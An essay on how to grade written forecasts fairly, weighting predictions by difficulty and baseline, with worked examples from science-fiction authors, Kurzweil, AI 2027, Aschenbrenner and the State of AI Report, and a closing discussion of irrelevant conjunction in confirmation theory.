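Karnofsky commissioned Arb's work to learn whether thoughtful people can say anything useful about the distant future. He chose Asimov, Clarke and Robert Heinlein because they were famous for entertaining fiction, not accurate forecasts. Arb searched about a third of their non-fiction, graded each prediction as right, wrong, or "ambiguous or near miss", and rated its difficulty from 1 (already generally known) to 5 (prescient, with no trend to go on). The table shows the share of predictions that came true. The middle column is recalculated from the published counts.

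| | Unclear cases left out | Unclear cases counted as misses | Difficulty 4 or 5 only, unclear cases left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 44% | 35% | 48% (10 of 21) |
| Clarke | 47% | 40% | 58% (14 of 24) |
| Heinlein | 32% | 28% | 6% (1 of 17) |

Being stricter about unclear cases lowers every score but leaves the ranking unchanged. Difficulty matters much more. Eighteen of Heinlein's 19 hits were on easier predictions, such as that nobody would travel through time, and he got almost none of his difficult predictions right. Asimov and Clarke did slightly better on difficult predictions than overall, though with so few predictions this may be luck.

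Arb's difficulty ratings are also opinions. Karnofsky found Asimov's correct predictions more impressive than Clarke's, even though Clarke scored higher on the difficult ones. He also disagreed when Arb lowered the difficulty of one of Clarke's best-known hits, that satellites would let people reach their friends anywhere on Earth. Arb gave a difficulty of 1 to Clarke's claim that a 92-year-old would begin "antideath hormone therapy" in 2002, even though this was not general knowledge in 1986.

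A five-point scale also gives easy claims too much weight. For a side analysis, Arb's spreadsheet weights each hit in proportion to its difficulty and subtracts nothing for a miss, so four hits on things everyone knew (difficulty 1) count as much as one hit at difficulty 4. If claims are scored by their gain over baseline instead, a claim with a 20% baseline can score about 31 times as much as one with a 95% baseline, and a confident miss loses points.

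The technology writer Dan Luu published a much harsher review of futurists in 2022. He started from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists, read their predictions as literally as he could and counted near misses as misses. None of the futurists he could score got more than 10% right. For Kurzweil, Luu used a list that a business partner of Kurzweil's had cited to support a claimed accuracy of 86%. He judged that 4 of the 59 predictions he could rate, or 7%, were correct.

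Karnofsky called Kurzweil's record somewhere between "mediocre" and "fine", partly because his predictions were so bold. Luu replied that boldness excuses a low hit rate only if the hits were bold too. Kurzweil's hits included the absence of a great economic collapse and the continued spread of cochlear implants. This is a strong argument for judging difficulty claim by claim, so that an author's reputation for daring doesn't raise the value of safe predictions that came true.

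Luu's criticism of the 2019 crowd assessment is less convincing because it relies on averaging, which pulls every disputed statement towards the middle of the scale. He noted that 12% of all ratings were "true", but only 3 of the 105 statements had an average rating that rounded to "true". Averaging also lowers the share rated "false", from 52% to about 30%. His 3% therefore measures how rarely the volunteers agreed that Kurzweil was right, rather than Kurzweil's accuracy.

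### How sure is "will"?

Even with a perfect list of components, a scorer can't tell how confident the author was. Karnofsky describes an assessment that found about 45% of the forecasts accurate in *The Year 2000*, a 1967 book by the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener. Luke Muehlhauser, a colleague of Karnofsky's, read the forecasts as made with 90% to 95% confidence and concluded that Kahn and Wiener were grossly overconfident. Karnofsky was more impressed that they had made interesting predictions and got nearly half of them right.

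The log score shows how both could be reasonable. Suppose an informed outsider would have given each forecast a 20% chance. With 45% of them coming true, the outsider's average log score is −1.22 bits. If "will" meant 90%, Kahn and Wiener averaged −1.90, much worse than the outsider. If it meant 70%, they averaged −1.19, slightly better. A grader of prose forecasts should try at least two readings of words like "will" and publish all the results. If the verdict depends on the reading, the wording was too unclear about confidence to support either verdict.

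### The same problem in automated fact-checking

Researchers who check the output of language models also need to split prose into claims. Sewon Min and colleagues proposed a widely used method in *FActScore* (2023). A model splits a text, such as a biography, into "atomic facts", which are short statements containing one piece of information each. It then checks them against a source such as Wikipedia:

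FActScore = number of supported facts / number of facts in the text

This hit-counting measures precision and not recall, as *FActScore* acknowledges, so a model can raise its score by writing fewer facts. *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version, also treats every fact as equally important.

Padding works very well against such a measure. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *CORE*, point out that a biography of Joe Biden could get a perfect score by repeating ten times that he is a human. Their remedy, called Core, chooses which claims deserve checking:

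1. An existing tool splits the text into claims.
2. The user or a language model lists statements that are true of almost any subject. For biographies, these might be that the person exists, breathes and is famous.
3. A model estimates how probable each claim is, given each statement on that list. The claim's weight is −log P, where P is the highest of these probabilities. Core drops claims that simply follow from the list.
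4. Another model checks which claims imply one another. "Michael Collins was a pilot" follows from "Michael Collins was the Command Module Pilot for Apollo 11", so Core can keep only one of them.
5. An optimisation program picks the set of compatible claims with the highest total weight, while requiring that enough of them really follow from the original text.
6. The fact-checker checks only these claims and reports the share that are true.

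The weight in step 3 has the same form as a forecaster's maximum gain over a baseline of P, so obvious claims get almost no weight.

Core can also penalize a text that backs both sides. If a text says that a coin landed heads and that it landed tails, grading the two claims separately gives 50%. Core instead selects the combined claim, "heads and tails", because its probability is lower than the product of the two claims' probabilities, and the score is then 0. Heinlein hedged in a similar way when he predicted in one place that the common cold would be conquered and in another that we would probably still be looking for a cure.

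To test Core, Jiang and colleagues trained Mistral 7B and the much older and weaker GPT-2 to write biographies full of obvious or repeated claims.

| Biographies | FActScore | FActScore with Core |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral, ordinary | 54.0% | 49.6% |
| Mistral, obvious claims | 83.0% | 36.2% |
| Mistral, repeated claims | 78.0% | 21.9% |
| GPT-2, obvious claims | 82.2% | 0.7% |
| GPT-2, repeated claims | 35.4% | 5.4% |

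Without Core, GPT-2 writing trivia easily outscored Mistral writing real biographies. In another test, Jiang and colleagues took ordinary biographies, made about half of the true claims false and then added padding. With enough padding, the altered biographies scored higher than the originals on FActScore, but they never did with Core. Core also worked on texts about culture, geography and medicine, though on medical questions it lowered the score of ordinary answers too, from 83.4% to 71.3%.

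A grader of forecasts could borrow most of this. The list in step 2 would contain what informed people took for granted on the publication date, such as that leading labs would release stronger models. Step 4 needs more work because it removes only claims that imply one another. Faster laptops don't imply faster supercomputers, so Core would keep both predictions even though the same trend drives them. Conditional baselines can handle this overlap. They also let surprising claims count for more in the final score, whereas Core uses its weights only to select claims, which it then counts equally.

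### Rebuilding a baseline after the fact

To weight an old claim, a grader needs to know how likely it looked before anyone knew the outcome. Commenters on *Assessing Kurzweil* disagreed about whether Kurzweil's correct prediction of China's economic rise had been obvious. One said it was, because in 1999 China was already the world's seventh-largest economy and was growing faster than the six larger ones. Another replied that very fast growth usually slows, that Japan's had stopped abruptly around 1990, and that anyone who found China's growth so predictable should bet on the next decade of it.

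Old surveys and prediction markets are the best evidence of how expected an outcome was, because they record what people believed at the time. Hindsight can still affect which records a grader finds. Web pages disappear, and people who were wrong about China have little reason to cite their old articles, so the surviving sources may make what happened look more expected than it was. A grader may also be tempted to pick the survey question that best fits the outcome. It helps to choose the source and date before looking up the answers, and to use the same source for claims that failed.

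A grader can instead extend a trend from the data available at publication. This doesn't require old opinions, but hindsight can influence which data, period and curve the grader chooses. Forecasters can choose just as freely. In 2001 Kurzweil wrote that life expectancy was growing by almost half a year every year, and predicted that the gain would exceed a year every year within a decade. Luu found that the real gain had been about 0.2 years per year in the United States and 0.3 worldwide. A grader should set one rule, such as extending the previous ten years of published data, and apply it to every claim. To get a probability, the grader also needs a range around the extended line, which can be estimated from the rule's past errors.

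The remaining option is to ask raters who don't know what happened. This is feasible for obscure claims, but nearly everyone knows how China's economy grew. One commenter argued that someone who read only old issues of *The Economist* would still bring more than a decade of later knowledge to them. A language model trained only on text from before the forecast could avoid this, if no later text had slipped into its training data. The wording of a question can bias even raters who don't know the outcome. Another reader of Armstrong's work suggested showing some people a prediction and others its opposite, and suspected that the shares agreeing with each would add up to more than 100%. Seeing a claim may also lead raters to give it a higher probability by suggesting a possibility they hadn't considered, as the question about Poland may have done in Istanbul.

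None of these methods is as good as asking people, before the outcomes are known, which predictions they agree with. One commenter remembered reading Kurzweil's book when it came out and marking in the margins which predictions seemed right. Another proposed in 2013 that Kurzweil make new predictions for 2023, that non-experts immediately say which ones they agreed with, and that someone compare the results ten years later. Graders can still collect such answers for AI forecasts whose dates haven't passed.

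## How have published AI forecasts been graded?

Graders have published scores for several well-known AI forecasts. The headline scores range from 20% to about 90%, but they measure different things, and most would change considerably if the graders had treated the easy claims differently. The forecasters rarely gave probabilities, so nobody can calculate exactly how much better they did than a baseline. For one forecast, a survey from a few months before publication shows what other people expected.

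### Progress at 65% of the predicted pace

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, April 2025) is a story about a fictional American company, OpenBrain, that automates its own research and has superhuman AI by the end of 2027. Many of its claims include dated figures. In February 2026, their research group, the AI Futures Project, graded the story's predictions for 2025 in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. For each numerical prediction, they estimated a pace of progress, which is 100% if events moved as fast as in the story and 50% if they moved half as fast.

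Their overall figure was about 65%. They averaged within each category first, so that computing power, the subject of 7 of the 15 predictions, would count once instead of seven times. Averaging the 15 predictions individually would have given a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, but those figures give a lot of weight to computing power, which was growing mostly on schedule.

This choice was sensible as well as stricter, and it could determine whether the story was more accurate than a more cautious forecast. If an outsider in April 2025 had expected half the story's pace, the midpoint between the two forecasts, measured by ratio, would be about 71% of the story's pace. The outsider would be closer to the truth if actual progress was at 65% of that pace, and the authors would be closer if it was at 75% or 84%.

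Averaging within a category can also hide differences between predictions. In a discussion on the website Second Thoughts, a critic cited the 80% grade for company finances. According to the reply, that grade combined revenue, which had grown faster than predicted, with valuation, which had moved at only 44% of the predicted pace.

Two other grades depended on the choice of starting point or comparison. One was for the coding "time horizon" measured by METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. The time horizon is the length of programming task, in human working time, that a model can complete 80% of the time. It grew at 1.04 times the pace implied by the authors' model but only 0.66 times the pace in their published graph, which contained an error. Readers in 2025 saw the graph, so 0.66 is the fairer grade for the forecast as published.

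The other was for uplift, meaning how much AI speeds up a company's research on AI software. It scored badly, partly because a METR trial found that experienced programmers took longer when they could use AI tools. The authors then lowered their estimate of the starting level of uplift. In a reply to readers, the AI Futures Project said its estimate for late 2025 was about the same as its original estimate for early 2025. The authors thought the low grade was arguably unfair because uplift had probably grown during the year. The grade is fair for the level of uplift they predicted, though harsh if it is meant to measure growth.

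The authors commented on the written descriptions instead of scoring them, and concluded that most were on pace. One long passage explained how companies train a language model on internet text, then teach it to follow instructions and a written specification. The authors noted that all of this was already true when they published, and added that "as predictions go, this was an easy one". Its baseline was 100%, so it could earn no credit. They also acknowledged a clear miss, having expected the leading company to be three to nine months ahead of its rivals when the actual lead was between zero and two months.

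Much of the late-2025 passage in AI 2027 describes Agent-1, OpenBrain's new model. One reader of the grading pointed out that, according to the forecast's graph, Agent-1 should have a time horizon of between a week and a month of work, which no real model had yet reached. The reader asked why the claims about Agent-1 were still mostly correct. A description can match existing models in many small ways even if they lack the ability that made the fictional model important.

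### The August and November regrades

In August 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) raised the estimate to between 70% and 90%. Some of the increase probably reflects real acceleration. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) had already reported that AI coding agents were improving faster than expected.

But the list of predictions had also changed. The authors removed the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, which included a large miss on coding, and the computing predictions for late 2025, which had mostly scored well. They also replaced one estimate of uplift with two. Dropping expired predictions is reasonable for measuring how fast AI is moving now, but it makes the new figure a poor update to the original story's grade, because nobody can tell how much of the rise came from events and how much from changes to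 the list.

The largest error in August was about public attention. The authors had measured how much Americans cared about AI with a survey question, which showed no increase. They wondered whether they should have chosen a better measure, since AI seemed much more prominent to them than a year earlier. A commenter on *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* trusted the survey more, because people who work on AI mostly hear from others who care about it. The person who replied agreed that readers should generally prefer the chosen measure to the authors' impressions, and also suggested leaving public attention out when estimating how fast AI's abilities are growing, since those abilities don't depend on public attention. That makes sense, but the error should still count in any grade of the story as a whole.

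In the mid-2026 chapter, "China Wakes Up", the boldest prediction failed while the details around it held up. The chapter said that China's best models would be about six months behind America's and that China would have about 12% of the world's AI computing power. In August the authors judged the first detail basically right and the second still reasonable. Both deserve little credit, because they mostly described a situation that already existed (the story has China "maintain" its 12%). The prediction that would have surprised people was that China's leader would commit fully to AI and begin to nationalise the country's AI research, with almost half of its AI computing then going to a group led by one company. As far as the authors could tell, none of this had happened.

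Uplift had lagged far behind the other measures in August, but by November it appeared to be ahead of the scenario. That month, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) discussed a METR estimate that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with perhaps 80% of the acceleration due to AI itself. They calculated that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, which put reality five months ahead of the scenario.

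If METR is right, this counts for far more than the computing predictions, because few people expected it. Even the authors had stopped expecting it so soon. In August, the most aggressive version of their model gave a probability below 4% to a speed-up of at least 1.7 by November. On the log score, that forecast would lose at least 4.6 bits, and the original story would score much better than the August revision.

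The estimate is very uncertain, though. METR would not be surprised by any overall speed-up between 1.3 and 3. At 1.3, with the same 80% share, AI would add a little over 20% to the pace of progress. In *AI 2027*, algorithms improve 50% faster by early 2026 and account for about half of progress, for an overall gain of roughly 25%. So at the low end of METR's range, reality would be most of a year behind the scenario instead of five months ahead.

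### Revenue and valuation at the end of 2026

In the story, the leading AI company also has annualized revenue of $55 billion and a valuation of $2.5 trillion at the end of 2026. Fortune (November 2026), in "Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter...", reported that Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $17 billion, or $68 billion annualized. The revenue prediction has therefore come true early.

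The predicted valuation is close to the actual one. Anthropic was worth roughly $1.75 trillion after its first day of public trading on 19 November ("Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever", Associated Press, November 2026). Its shares were then 17% above their offer price. By 4 December they were about 45% above it ("OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating...", Fortune, December 2026). That implies a valuation of around $2.2 trillion, almost 90% of the predicted figure, though the price has been volatile.

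The revenue figure was bold when it was published. In the AI Digest survey described below, the median forecast for the combined revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $16 billion at the end of 2025, and many respondents expected revenue to double or triple each year. Another year at that rate would bring the combined revenue to between $32 billion and $48 billion, which is less than the story's figure for one company.

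This prediction was easier to meet because OpenBrain is fictional, so its figures can be compared with those of whichever real company is ahead. The February grading used OpenAI, but the company that passed $55 billion is Anthropic. At least one leading company was more likely to reach $55 billion than OpenAI in particular, and a baseline for the prediction should account for that.

### A survey from the same period

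Around the turn of 2025, the website AI Digest asked people to forecast AI progress over the coming year. Epoch AI, a research group, later compared the median answers with what happened. The answers give a baseline for what people expected at the time, though the 421 respondents weren't typical outsiders. Most were early in their AI careers. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, and three-quarters gave such machines more than a 10% chance of leading to something as bad as human extinction.

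The table compares six claims from the story with the survey. Cybench uses hacking competitions, OSWorld uses simple computer tasks, RE-Bench uses AI research problems, and SWE-bench Verified uses real software problems. A score of 1 on RE-Bench matches human experts.

| Claim | Survey median | Story | Outcome | Closer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | 62% | 85% | 82% | Story |
| OSWorld | 60% | 80% | 72.6% | Story |
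| RE-Bench | 1.1 | 1.3 | 1.13 | Survey |
| SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | about 80% | 85% | 74.5% | Survey |
| Annualized revenue, end of 2025 | $16 billion for three companies | $18 billion for the leader alone | $30.4 billion for the three; OpenAI about $20 billion | Story |
| AI gives substantial help with biological weapons | 30% probability | Happens by late 2025 | Yes | Story |

The survey asked about the end of 2025, while the story's first three figures were for early 2026. The 80% for SWE-bench Verified is the midpoint between 72%, the best score when respondents made their forecasts, and 88%, the score they expected a year later.

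The last row can be scored in bits because it has a real probability from a survey. The survey asked whether OpenAI would raise its rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk from medium to high, which could happen if a model meaningfully helped people with only basic training. The median answer was 30%, and OpenAI did raise the rating. If a reader takes the story to mean an 80% chance, it gains about 1.4 bits over the survey median. The February grading counted both this claim and the description of how companies train models as correct, but the description earned no bits.

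The benchmark forecasts can be roughly scored by treating each one as the centre of a bell curve with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. On that assumption, the story gains 1.25 bits on Cybench and 0.33 bits on OSWorld. The 15-point spread is invented, and a narrower one would make every gain and loss larger.

Neither result is secure. *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* (2025) explains that the survey listed 35% as the best Cybench score so far, although a US government institute had already measured 45%. If the correct figure had also raised the median forecast by 10 points, the story would have gained only 0.3 bits. For OSWorld, Epoch AI first recorded an outcome of 66.3% and later changed it to 72.6%. With the earlier number, the survey's forecast is closer and the story loses about half a bit. *Checking in on AI-2027* points out that the benchmark also changed after the story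 came out.

The story drew on about three more months of news than the survey's respondents had, which was a considerable advantage in early 2025. Two of its writers had also answered the survey. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* (2026) lists Thomas Larsen 16th and Kokotajlo 41st out of 413. The group's staff did particularly well on Cybench, and these two did worst on RE-Bench, where they expected too much progress. This matches the table, so the extra months of news probably don't fully explain the pattern.

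The survey also shows how counting correct answers can make a forecast look better than it was. Besides the question about biological and similar risks, two others about OpenAI's risk ratings could be resolved. Respondents gave a 60% chance that the cybersecurity rating would rise and a 65% chance that the model autonomy rating would, and both rose. If any probability on the correct side of 50% counts as a hit, the median forecaster got two out of three. The log scores for cybersecurity, autonomy and biological risks are −0.74, −0.62 and −1.74 bits. They total −3.10, slightly worse than the −3.00 for answering 50% every time. A fourth question, about persuasion, could not be scored because OpenAI dropped that category in April 2025.

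Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting world events, underestimated AI most. If they had supplied the baseline, the story would probably gain more on the benchmarks than it does in the table.

### Kokotajlo's earlier story

Kokotajlo wrote *What 2026 Looks Like* in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. When he went through it with Collier this year, she called his predictions "frighteningly accurate". He had described models that write notes to themselves before answering, which is now standard, and systems in which several models divide up a task and review one another's work. He expected training runs costing over $100 million by 2023, American restrictions on chip exports to China in 2024, and AI assistants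 in 2026. The restrictions came in 2022.

His record on society and chip supply was much worse. He expected AI propaganda and censorship to become so effective that American liberals and conservatives would use separate sets of online technology by 2026. He thought the chip shortage would ease in 2024 as new factories opened, but the factories were late and the shortage got worse. He also wrongly predicted that companies would train no substantially bigger models in 2024.

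Accounting for difficulty improves this record, because the predictions that came true were probably among the harder ones. Kokotajlo says he was only working out the obvious next step at each point, but a step that is obvious to someone who has thought it through can still surprise most informed people. Collier recalled that few people in 2021 expected AI revenue to reach the level Kokotajlo predicted for 2023. Kokotajlo also made some safer predictions, such as that AI would not noticeably raise economic growth by 2026. Nobody seems to have asked outsiders about any of these claims in 2021, and the interview doesn't cover every prediction in the essay, so the record can't be given as a reliable percentage.

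His prediction about AI agents should be graded as two claims. He was right that by 2025 agents would use computers, browse the internet and work for long periods, but wrong about how companies would train them. He expected language models to learn by playing games, especially the negotiation game Diplomacy. Companies instead trained them on mathematics, programming and web research.

The propaganda prediction is harder to grade. Kokotajlo thinks it was basically wrong, but he also thinks the effect could be as large as he predicted without anyone noticing, because the people who run bot networks don't publish their results. If nobody can measure the effect, a grader should leave its size unscored. The prediction that political groups would separate into their own versions of the internet can be scored, and it was wrong.

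### Aschenbrenner's essay

In June 2024, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in *Situational Awareness* that AI able to do the work of an AI researcher was plausible by 2027, that superintelligence could soon follow, and that the US government would take charge of the project. *How did Leopold do?*, a March 2026 evaluation, called revenue his clearest miss. He had predicted $100 billion a year by the middle of 2026, but the most generous estimate in March was $60 billion. A commenter replied that being wrong by less than a factor of two, with three months still to go, didn't seem bad. Aschenbrenner's prediction didn't include a range, so its wording doesn't establish how large an error should count as a miss.

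Another commenter there had built a scorecard of eight predictions. In its June version, three were on track, one was wrong, two were open and two were too early to grade.

| Verdict in June 2026 | Predictions |
|---|---|
| On track | Models outperform college graduates; computing and algorithms keep improving at the expected rate; spending on AI accelerates |
| Wrong | Open-source models fade, leaving the US with a lasting lead |
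| Open | AI does the work of an AI researcher by 2027; the US government starts its own AGI project |
| Too early | An intelligence explosion between 2027 and 2029; superintelligence gives one side a decisive advantage in the 2030s |

Counting only the four claims with a verdict gives 75% accuracy. But at least one of the successes continues a trend that was well established in 2024, and the most extreme claims haven't been tested. "On track" is also a weaker verdict than "true", because a trend can stop before the date in the forecast. The spending prediction may deserve more credit than it seems to now. Investment exceeded even Aschenbrenner's figures, and a comparison with what people expected in 2024 would show how surprising that was.

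The one failure depends partly on how the claim is divided. As Aschenbrenner expected, the very best models are still proprietary, but that was the safer half of his claim. The scorecard graded the broader, riskier claim that open models would fall behind, and they were only about three to six months behind the leaders. That claim was also more important, because Aschenbrenner wanted labs to guard their models and methods as state secrets, and secrecy is worth much less if rivals can download something nearly as good a few months later. Under a criterion set in advance, the verdict would change if the gap exceeded 18 months for two generations of models in a row.

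### A record going back to 2018

The State of AI Report has the longest record of these forecasters, with 69 graded predictions.

| Predictions made in | Hits | Partials | Misses | Hits only | Half credit for partials |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018–2024 | 31 | 8 | 20 | 53% | 59% |
| 2025 | 2 | 5 | 3 | 20% | 45% |
| All years | 33 | 13 | 23 | 48% | 57% |

The half marks make little difference in most years, but they more than double the score for 2025. At least three of the five 2025 forecasts that got half marks joined two claims with "and": one about data centres and elections, one about Trump's order and the Supreme Court, and one that an AI film would win major audience praise and spark a backlash. A short film called *Thanksgiving Day* won a festival's public vote, and a cinema chain then declined to show it after a backlash, but the graders found no evidence of wider acclaim.

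One of the two hits was also graded generously. The forecasters had predicted that a Chinese lab would overtake the American leaders on a major leaderboard, and gave the overall rankings by LMArena and Artificial Analysis as examples. The State of AI Report counted this as a hit because the Chinese model Kimi K3 ranked first on a web development leaderboard, though it noted that the model didn't lead overall. If the graders had marked the prediction as partly correct, the year's figures would have been 10% and 40%.

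Ten predictions are a small sample. If the forecasters' earlier hit rate of 53% still applied and the outcomes were independent, they would get two or fewer hits about 4% of the time. So the 2025 questions may have been harder, or the forecasters may have had bad luck.

The forecasters argue that a coin toss is the wrong comparison because most of their predictions concern specific events that rarely happen in a given year. However, they haven't published any baseline probabilities for those events. Getting 48% of the predictions right is impressive if informed outsiders would have given the events an average probability of 20%, but poor if they would have given 60%.

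The same gap makes the results by topic hard to interpret. In July, with half credit for partly correct predictions, the forecasters scored 75% on industry, 44% on hardware and 38% on both geopolitics and investment. They concluded that they were better at predicting technology companies than governments and dealmakers. Kokotajlo's two stories seem to follow a similar pattern. But the industry questions may have been easier, and the geopolitics score comes from only four predictions.

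### Sceptical forecasts

*My AI Predictions for 2027* is a list by a sceptic who thought the AI Futures Project was "way off" and imagined gloating about it at Christmas 2027. One of the project's forecasters replied that the list seemed to amount to saying that timelines were longer than 2027, and that "we actually all agree on that". The reason, according to the *AI 2027* website, is that its authors considered 2027 the single most likely year when they published, but each thought a later date was more likely than not.

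Even the people the sceptic meant to refute therefore gave the sceptic's main negative prediction a probability above 50%. If it comes true, it can score less than one bit better than their forecasts, and its gain over a typical outsider's forecast would be smaller still. The list also predicts that AI will stay on task much longer without supervision, especially on well-specified tasks. That prediction continued an obvious trend, so it is worth very little.

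The sceptic's explanation is riskier. The sceptic compares a language model to someone solving a deep problem who must stop every ten seconds, write down one word and forget everything else. If that limit is real, models should keep failing at some kinds of problem however much companies spend on them. This would be a valuable prediction if the sceptic named the problems and gave a date. The forecaster who replied asked for something similar, the year by which the sceptic thought there was a 50% chance of a superhuman coder.

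The same negative prediction would be much bolder now. In November, Lifland and colleagues each put the chance that AI would be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028 at between 35% and 65%. But a sceptic who made the prediction earlier is still scored against the baseline from that time.

The forecasting company FutureSearch (2026) took a more specific sceptical position. In early 2025, its forecasters studied the story's models and concluded that superhuman coders would take longer to arrive because of research bottlenecks, commercial incentives and government intervention. A year later, they found many of the story's details "scarily close" to reality. That is a reason to give the story credit for those details, but it doesn't settle the disagreement about superhuman coders, a prediction that has its own date and should be scored separately.

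The AI Digest survey offers a fairer test of risky scepticism. Half the respondents gave a lower number than the median on each question, so predicting an outcome below the median was roughly an even bet by their standards. The survey had seven numerical questions: five on benchmarks, one on revenue and one on public concern about technology. A sceptic who bet on the lower side every time would have won two. SWE-bench Verified finished at 80.9% instead of 88%, and about 0.6% of Americans named computers or technology as the country's most important problem, instead of 2%. The sceptic would have lost the other five, though two were very close. (The outcome was 1.13 against a median of 1.1 on RE-Bench, and 40.7% against 40% on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems.)

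Someone who gave each of these seven bets a 70% chance would have scored 2.7 bits lower than someone who gave each 50%. The benchmark results partly reflect the same improvement in models, so the seven bets provide less evidence than seven independent questions would. They suggest that in 2025 sceptics did better when they doubted the public's interest in AI than when they doubted AI progress.

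## When do early successes support the later steps of a story?

The early predictions in *AI 2027* have scored fairly well, but the date for its boldest claim, superhuman AI by the end of 2027, hasn't arrived. Early successes sometimes make the ending of a story more likely. This depends on whether people who doubt the ending expected the same early events, and on whether what we learned from those events is relevant to the ending.

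### A free ride for an unrelated claim

Suppose a story combines a near-term claim N, with a probability of 50%, and a long-term claim L, with a probability of 10%. The two claims are independent, so the whole story has a probability of 5%. Then N comes true.

| | Before | After N comes true |
|---|---|---|
| N | 50% | 100% |
| L | 10% | 10% |
| N and L | 5% | 10% |

The story is now twice as probable, because one of the ways it could have failed is gone, but the probability of L has not changed. A reader who hears that events have "supported the story" and takes this as support for L becomes more confident in L without any evidence for it.

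Philosophers of science call this the problem of irrelevant conjunction. Hawthorne and Fitelson (2004), in *Re-solving Irrelevant Conjunction with Probabilistic Independence*, trace it to an older theory in which evidence confirms any hypothesis that logically implies it. If a hypothesis implies the evidence, so does the same hypothesis with something else added, and the addition gets "a free confirmational ride". They take a Bayesian approach, in which evidence confirms a claim if it raises the claim's probability. The problem remains, because learning N raises the probability of "N and L".

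Mayo (2013), in *Bayesian Confirmation Philosophy and the Tacking Paradox (iv)*, gives a more extreme example. Measurements of how much the sun bends starlight support Einstein's theory of gravity, so they also raise the probability of the combined claim that Einstein's theory is right and that the water released from the Fukushima nuclear plant has acceptable levels of radioactivity. If evidence for a claim is also evidence for everything the claim implies, which is plausible, then the starlight measurements are evidence that the water's radioactivity is acceptable. By the same reasoning, any evidence that confirms something confirms almost anything else.

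Fitelson avoids this by rejecting the principle, and the table shows why he is right. "N and L" implies L, so L can never be less probable than the story. But L was already at 10%, and the story's probability only rose to match it. The principle holds for how probable the claims are at any one time, but not for how much their probabilities change. A commenter on Mayo's article compared this to the difference between a stock and a flow.

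### How much support does the story get?

Hawthorne and Fitelson call an added claim irrelevant if it doesn't change how strongly the original hypothesis predicts the evidence. They prove that evidence for the hypothesis then also supports the hypothesis and the addition combined, but usually less. If support means the increase in probability, the combined claim's increase equals the hypothesis's increase multiplied by the probability of the addition given the hypothesis. In the example, N rises by 50 percentage points and the story by a tenth of that, or 5 points. The combined claim also gets less support on another common measure, which compares the probability of the evidence if a claim is true with its probability if the claim is false.

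The result fails for a third measure, the ratio of the new probability to the old one, because the probabilities of N and the story both double. Measuring improbability in bits, as Yudkowsky suggested, amounts to using this ratio. The story started with 4.3 bits of improbability and lost one when N came true. The remaining 3.3 bits all come from L, so this measure won't mislead a reader who remembers that the lost bit came from N.

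In *Irrelevant Conjunction*, Crupi and Tentori (2010) imagine a Dr Cheap, who learns that new evidence counts against his hypothesis and responds by adding an unrelated one, because the evidence counts less heavily against the pair. Suppose disappointing results cut the probability of N from 50% to 25%, and the story's probability falls from 5% to 2.5%. Measured by the change in probability, N loses 25 percentage points and the story only 2.5, so a forecaster could make a setback look smaller by adding unlikely claims.

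They prove that none of eight standard measures both reduces the credit for good news and keeps the full penalty for bad news. Their alternative, Z, measures how far the evidence moves a claim towards certainty. For good news, Z is the increase in probability divided by the gap between the original probability and 100%. For bad news, it is the decrease divided by the original probability.

| | Change for N | Change for "N and L" | Z for N | Z for "N and L" |
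|---|---|---|---|---|
| N comes true | +50 points | +5 points | +1 | +0.05 |
| N falls to 25% | −25 points | −2.5 points | −0.5 | −0.5 |

Someone could instead accept that adding an irrelevant claim weakens the effect of both favorable and unfavorable evidence. Crupi and Tentori object that this gives strange results when evidence refutes a claim outright. If N turns out to be false, "N and L" is also impossible, yet its probability falls by only 5 points while N's falls by 50. Z gives both −1, the lowest possible score.

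Z is the better measure for grading a whole story with one number. But it still gives the story a small positive score when N comes true, so, as Mayo points out, the original problem remains. She agrees with the philosopher Clark Glymour that it is little comfort that the starlight doesn't confirm the claim about the water if the starlight still confirms that claim combined with Einstein's theory.

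### Does support have to reach every part?

Maher (2004) argues in *Bayesianism and Irrelevant Conjunction* that evidence can support a claim even when it is irrelevant to part of that claim, so there is no problem to solve. Before two fair coins are tossed, the chance that both land heads is 1/4. If the first lands heads, that chance rises to 1/2, even though the first result doesn't change the chance of heads on the second.

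The philosopher Gerhard Schurz proposes a stricter standard, "genuine confirmation". Full genuine confirmation requires the evidence to raise the probability of every part of a hypothesis that goes beyond the evidence itself. When N comes true, the only such part of "N and L" is L, and L's probability doesn't change, so N doesn't genuinely confirm the story. A weaker form, partial genuine confirmation, requires the evidence to support only some of the remaining parts and count against none of them. For example, good results on a coding test might support a story's claims about next year's coding tools without changing the probability of its claims about a war over Taiwan.

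Schurz also shows that however much evidence accumulates, if none of it bears on L, the probability of the whole story can't rise above the probability of L. In the example, the story would stay at 10% or less even after a hundred successful near-term predictions.

Maher rejects the requirement that support reach every part, and in some cases it would be misleading. *How to Confirm the Conjunction of Disconfirmed Hypotheses* (2022) shows that evidence can make a combination more probable while making each of its parts less probable. Suppose two rival labs each have a 40% chance of letting AI run their research, with a 10% chance that both do. The chances that only the first does, only the second does, and neither does are then 30% each. Now suppose we learn only that the labs will follow the same policy. This leaves "both" and "neither" as the only possibilities, so the chance of both rises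 from 10% to 25%, while the chance for each lab falls from 40% to 25%. Under that requirement, this isn't genuine confirmation, but anyone who fears that both labs will let AI run their research has good reason to be more worried.

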